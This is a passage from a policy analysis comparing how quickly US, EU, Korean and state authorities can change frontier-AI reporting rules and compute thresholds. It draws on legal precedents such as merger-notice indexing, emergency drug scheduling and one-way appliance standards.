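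In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The bill would also let the president use Title I's contract powers only in declared emergencies, which would limit compelled production but not surveys. None of the changes in the Congressional Research Service's summary mentions AI. In mid-August the bill still had no counterpart in the Senate.

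Two Republican representatives also tried to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill in June. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed only moving the expiry date to 2031, while Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the whole modernisation bill. Another short extension is possible. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) includes a stopgap federal funding law running into January or March 2027 among the likely outcomes, and the act's last extension was part of such a law.

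There is no public sign that anyone in the administration or Congress has proposed using the act for AI reports again. The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Its June 2026 order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called this approach "self-policing". The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials created on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. It could recommend compulsory reports, though nothing so far suggests that it will.

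Another order that Trump signed in September could indirectly affect a future rule. Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order places no duties on companies but gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. The 2024 proposal borrowed its definition of AI from the existing statute. If Congress changed that definition and the Bureau revived its proposal unchanged, the rule could cover different technology.

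In Congress, Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. A new statute would create these duties, so they would not depend on how a court reads the Defense Production Act or when it next expires.

Until Congress passes such a law, section 705 would be the quicker way for an administration to get answers. Commerce wouldn't need a new AI order, because Executive Order 13603 of 2012 already delegates the power to collect information to it, and its regulations on industrial surveys remain in place. The first AI survey took 88 days to send, and one to two months seems realistic for another that starts from the old questions.

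Sometimes the possibility of a compulsory survey is enough to get companies to report. In September 2021, during a chip shortage, Commerce asked chip makers and their customers for supply data, and Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she would compel answers if too few companies volunteered them. Commerce received more than 150 responses, including from nearly all the large manufacturers.

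## How long each route takes, and how a power can be drafted to work faster

Preparation and political disagreement cause most of the delay in changing a disclosure rule, and legally required waiting periods cause much less. The table shows the minimum time the law requires, the time officials or legislators have taken, and, in the last column, an estimate of how long a new change would take.

| Route | Shortest period the law requires | Time observed | Estimate for a new change |
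|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Three months of scrutiny, or less if Parliament and Council both clear it | 30 months (researcher data access) | 15 months, or 5.5 at best |
| EU designation of one model | No fixed period | No known case | 3 to 6 months |
| EU guidelines | No fixed period | 3 months from draft to final text | About 3 months |
| EU code of practice or data template | No fixed period | 9 months (code), 6 months (template) | Probably less for a revision |
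| EU request for information | No fixed period | 3 weeks after the powers began | Weeks |
| South Korean decree | Normally 40 days of comments, then 30 days before new duties apply | 71 and 61 days from public notice | 4.5 months |
| New York agency rule on reports | 60 days of comments, or none in an emergency | None yet | 5 months |
| US survey under the Defense Production Act | No fixed period | 88 days | 1 to 2 months |
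| US standing rule under the same act | 30 days of comments | Unfinished after 448 days | Unclear |
| California ordinary statute | Effective on 1 January after enactment | None yet for the definitions | 19 months from close of public input |
| California urgency statute | Effective on signature | None yet for the definitions | 11 months from close of public input |
| New York statute | Effective on signature, if the bill says so | 3 months to signature, 12 to effect | 4 months |
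| Illinois statute | Effective on signature, if the bill says so | None yet for an amendment | 7 months |
| EU legislation | Eight weeks for national parliaments to examine the proposal | 250 days (Digital Omnibus), 39 months (AI Act) | 8 months or more |

The EU's act on researcher data access took ten times as long as the three months that the law required for scrutiny. South Korea's government stayed much closer to its minimum. Its two decrees, the American survey and the EU's act on supervision fees all moved fast, and in each case officials had to finish by a certain date. A deadline doesn't guarantee speed, since the EU's code of practice came out more than two months late. None of the powers to change a compute threshold has a deadline for its use.

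### Why the Digital Omnibus moved quickly

The Digital Omnibus on AI took just over eight months from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March and the Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliament's research service. They reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June.

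A delegated act, which is meant to save the full legislature work, typically takes about nine months from published draft to entry into force. The Omnibus went through the full legislature and was slightly faster, taking just over eight months from proposal to entry into force.

The main reason was a deadline that almost everyone wanted to beat. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the rules would have applied anyway if the Omnibus had failed. The Omnibus entered into force six days before the original deadline and postponed the rules to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

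The institutions also took shortcuts. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, and its call for evidence lasted only four weeks, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Two months before the proposal, the Parliament had urged the Commission to assess the impact of every legislative proposal. The law took effect on the third day after publication instead of the usual twentieth. When the proposal came out, a lawyer at Bird & Bird told Armangau to expect resistance, because the process bypassed the usual assessments and reopened laws that MEPs had just passed. The resistance that followed changed the law's content more than its timing.

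The postponement did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 10^25 threshold stayed the same. Legislators had no 2 August deadline for changing it, and governments that wanted a change would have had to agree on a number. An amendment would have given the Parliament and the Council another point to argue about when they were short of time.

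The Omnibus did give the Commission more power to change other rules. The Commission can limit duties for products under overlapping sector laws, but the text agreed by the European Parliament and Council requires that the overall level of protection not fall. The Commission must also write requirements for AI into the EU's machinery law, and it can update a technical list used to approve the bodies that test AI products. But legislators took away one power that concerned general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU.

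The Parliament and the Council also rejected a more flexible timetable. Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards were ready, with the dates in 2027 and 2028 as a backstop. The two institutions turned the backstop into fixed dates because companies otherwise wouldn't have known when the rules would start. The drawback, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), is that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Anyone who proposes a quicker power over AI thresholds should expect the same objection, and legislators may again prefer a worse date that companies can plan for.

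### How far AI moves in the meantime

The Commission would need nine months for a delegated act if it had the drafts ready. If the compute in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, it would grow by a factor of 2.8 to 3.3 in that time.

Training compute is only one measure of progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, in terms of how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates show slower growth. The UK's AI Security Institute, using an 80% success rate, put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The table uses four months.

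| Route | Time to effect | Growth in the largest training runs | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey | 3 months | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| South Korean decree | 4.5 months | 1.7 to 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| EU delegated act, drafts ready | 9 months | 2.8 to 3.3 times | 4.8 times |
| EU delegated act, typical | 15 months | 5.7 to 7.5 times | 13 times |
| California ordinary statute | 19 months | 9 to 13 times | 27 times |

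The last column is the less reliable of the two. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that length by spring 2026. The trend may have slowed or sped up since then without anyone being able to measure the change. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, the tasks models can complete would become more than eight times longer in nine months.

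These figures make a strong case for speed, but a faster procedure wouldn't help officials choose the right threshold. If the procedure took nine months instead of 15, training runs would grow 3.3-fold in that time instead of 7.5-fold. Published estimates of how fast training gets cheaper lead to thresholds that differ several hundredfold after two years. Officials are therefore more likely to choose the wrong threshold than to adopt the right one too late. The best argument for a quick power is that officials could correct a bad threshold before it did much harm.

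### Thresholds that adjust themselves

The surest way to save time is to write a formula into the law, so that officials have no decision to make. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States have had to notify the antitrust authorities first. Congress set the minimum deal size at $15 million and left it there for 24 years. In 2000 it raised the figure to $50 million and ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to adjust it every year from 2005 in line with gross national product. The FTC publishes the new figure each January, and it takes effect 30 days later. In February 2026 it rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million without a vote in Congress, and companies had little to lobby about.

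This works because government statisticians publish gross national product for other reasons, and no merging company can noticeably change it. AI has no equivalent statistic. Epoch AI's compute figures are careful estimates, but an authority that relied on them would let a private group set the scope of the law. The EU could build its own series from the documentation that providers already have to keep. Even then, a single very large model could shift the index, as with any relative threshold.

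While training runs keep growing, indexing a compute threshold to their size can only loosen the rules. An early version of California's SB 1047 contained an index that would have tightened them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any other model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a 2026 model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations performs like a 2024 model trained with 8.1 × 10^26, so that version would have covered the Californian company in the running example without any official having to act.

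Its lawyers would have struggled to know this in advance, however. The bill referred to common benchmarks without choosing any, and the company would have had to predict its model's scores before training. After industry objected, legislators replaced the test with a second condition, that a model also cost more than $100 million to train. That reversed the direction of the automatic adjustment, since falling prices would have released models from the law. Erben and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, which implies about $70 million for a run of 10^26. If cloud prices were similar, models just above the compute threshold would already have been exempt.

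A legislature could write a schedule into the law that lowers the threshold over time, for example by half every January. The rule would tighten like the first SB 1047 test but be as predictable as the merger threshold, because developers could see the schedule years ahead. Nobody knows the right rate, though, so the agency would need the power to suspend a cut, and companies would lobby it to do so before each one.

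### Acting first and consulting afterwards

American drug law has an emergency procedure for drugs that appear faster than officials can study them. To put a drug under the strictest controls, the government normally needs a scientific evaluation from the health department and a formal rulemaking. Since 1984 the Attorney General has been able to skip both steps when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Drug Enforcement Administration, which exercises the power, must give 30 days' notice. Its order then lasts two years and can be extended once, by a year, while the agency works on a permanent rule.

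On 29 December 2017 the agency announced that it would control all illicit substances chemically related to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The order took effect 39 days later. Until then, a laboratory could avoid the controls by slightly altering a molecule, and officials had to control each new version separately. An authority that designates AI models one at a time has much the same problem. A temporary order that lowered the compute threshold would cover a dangerous model, its successors and competitors' equivalents.

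Suppose the California Department of Technology had this power and officials learned in January that the model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations was helping criminals break into hospitals. With a 30-day notice period, the company could owe incident reports by the end of February. Under an ordinary statute, it would probably owe none until the following January.

The fentanyl order also shows the risk that a temporary rule can become permanent without anybody examining it properly. The order was meant to last two years and expire in February 2020, but few legislators wanted to be responsible for letting it lapse. Congress extended it repeatedly and made the controls permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after they began. This risk is a real objection on grounds of democratic control, but it is a weaker objection to a reporting duty than to a criminal ban, because keeping a reporting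 duty too long mostly creates paperwork. An AI statute could limit the damage by forbidding the agency to renew an order on the same evidence.

A version of this idea has reached Congress. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act as introduced contains an emergency authority alongside its reporting and audit duties, though Representative Trahan is now rewriting the bill.

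The US Commerce Department can issue export controls without advance notice, even when there is no emergency, because Congress exempted these rules from the ordinary rulemaking statute. On 7 October 2022 the Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China. Some took effect that day and the rest within two weeks, and the Bureau took comments afterwards.

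*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recommends that Congress similarly exempt any future system of model licences from both White House review and public comment, so that the rules can keep pace with the technology. Exempting a reporting rule could save up to eight months, because two White House reviews and a comment period can together take that long.

But comments also catch mistakes. If the Bureau's 2024 reporting rule had taken effect on publication, its possible "training run" loophole would have been in force from the first day. Skipping comments also doesn't stop companies from lobbying. A large developer can call officials while they are drafting, but an academic or a small company often learns of a rule only when the agency publishes it. To get the speed, Congress could let a rule apply at once and lapse after six months unless the agency had answered public comments and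 confirmed it. Industry would still have more access than anyone else, but its arguments would be on the record.

Export controls also show how easily the next government can undo a rule made this way. In its last week, the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and most companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

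Some EU laws have an urgency procedure that lets a delegated act apply before the Parliament and the Council have examined it. For example, Russia banned most European fruit on 7 August 2014, at the height of the peach harvest. Two weeks later the Commission adopted a delegated act to support peach and nectarine growers, and the act took effect the next day.

European Commission pages on Article 97 show that the Omnibus amended the article in several places without adding an urgency procedure. Adding one would cut about three months from the typical 15-month calendar by removing the wait for scrutiny, but the Commission would still need evidence and a draft. It has no settled method for choosing a compute threshold, whereas in 2014 it already knew how to compensate farmers. An urgency procedure would therefore help most if the Commission kept an up-to-date draft ready.

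### Review dates and approval by default

A fixed review date gives officials a reason to do that preparation, and it also helps companies. Arnold and Bernardo's comments to the experts who advised California's governor, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), recommend regular reviews with set procedures and timelines so that changes don't take developers by surprise. They also recommend letting the agency act between reviews when necessary.

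A legal deadline for reviewing a rule may not make a regulator act on time, but it can help others get a court to order the review. The US Clean Air Act, for example, tells the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency set its standard for lead in 1978 and hadn't revised it when campaigners sued in 2004. A court ordered it to complete a review, and in October 2008 the agency made the standard ten times stricter. The EU's compute threshold has no review deadline.

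Five years would be far too long for AI. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year, but that would require permanent staff and give companies two chances a year to lobby. A yearly review with a power to act sooner seems a better balance. The AI Act already provides for regular review of its list of banned practices, and legislators could require a review of the compute threshold on the same dates.

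A review still achieves nothing if the legislature ignores the result, which is the weakness of California's arrangement. Congress avoided a similar problem when closing military bases. Most members accepted that the country had too many, but each fought to keep the ones at home, so Congress let an independent commission draw up a list of closures. The president had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against them within 45 days. Congress did not block any of the five lists produced between 1988 and 2005.

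If SB 53 worked this way, new definitions recommended by the Department of Technology would take effect unless the Legislature rejected them. If the department recommended them on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature had 45 days to reject them, they could apply from mid-February, about eight and a half months after public input closed. The present route takes 19 months if the Legislature acts promptly, and could continue indefinitely if it doesn't.

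The arrangement gives up some democratic control, and how much depends on who can block a change. In the EU, either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act on its own. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A president who supported the agency could therefore protect a new threshold unless two-thirds of each house voted to override the veto.

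The legislature can keep more control by limiting in advance what officials may choose. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause, a sentence in the statute that limits future updates. One of their examples would let an agency extend a law to models that are "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain", or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. That wording would cover a model that leads the field only in breaking into computers, which SB 53's references to the frontier may not cover. It would also prevent the agency from extending the law to ordinary chatbots.

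Their other concern is that state agencies may lack the expertise to update definitions well. Drafting can help a little, for example by assigning the task to the agency that receives the incident reports, but the legislature also has to fund that agency. A small staff with a strong power and a short deadline might depend on the largest developers for data and technical advice, and that dependence can lead a regulator to see the industry's interests as its own.

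### Powers that only tighten

A legislature can keep the next government from weakening a rule by letting officials make it stricter but never weaker. American law does this for household appliance efficiency standards. In January 2001, in the last days of an outgoing administration, the Energy Department raised the minimum efficiency of central air conditioners from 10 to 13 on the industry's scale. The new administration lowered the minimum to 12. A federal appeals court ruled in January 2004 that this was illegal, because the statute forbids the Department to lower a standard once it has issued it. The standard of 13 took effect in 2006.

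If the same kind of clause had protected the export rule on model weights, the Trump administration would have needed Congress to repeal it. The clause would also have made any mistakes in the rule harder to fix, which is a serious drawback when the technology is changing so fast.

This drawback is probably decisive for a compute threshold. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more models every year, including many that are no longer near the frontier, whereas the air conditioner standard in force in 2006 did not become unreasonable over time. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the definition should cover only a relatively small number of models whose capabilities justify exceptional rules. An authority that could never raise the threshold could not keep the category that small. It might also hesitate to lower the threshold in an emergency because it could not reverse the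 decision, so a power meant to tighten the rules could leave them unchanged.

One-way powers suit the content of reports better. Adding a question about models that escape from tests imposes a modest burden, and an unnecessary question does limited harm. A legislature could let an agency add such questions freely but require a new statute to remove those the legislature wrote into the law itself. The Omnibus has a less rigid version, which requires that the overall level of protection not fall. Officials can drop a duty that another law has made redundant, but they have to justify doing so, and a court can check their reasons.

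A two-layer definition of the threshold would be safer. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes schemes in which the legislature writes a basic definition and an agency adds a more detailed one that it can update. The statute's definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, while the agency's is quicker to change. Congress could, for instance, set a threshold of 10^26 operations in a statute and let the Commerce Department set a lower one for two years at a time. If the next administration cancelled the lower threshold, developers above 10^26 would still have to report. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, had no statutory threshold beneath it, so the reporting duties ended for everyone when President Trump revoked it.
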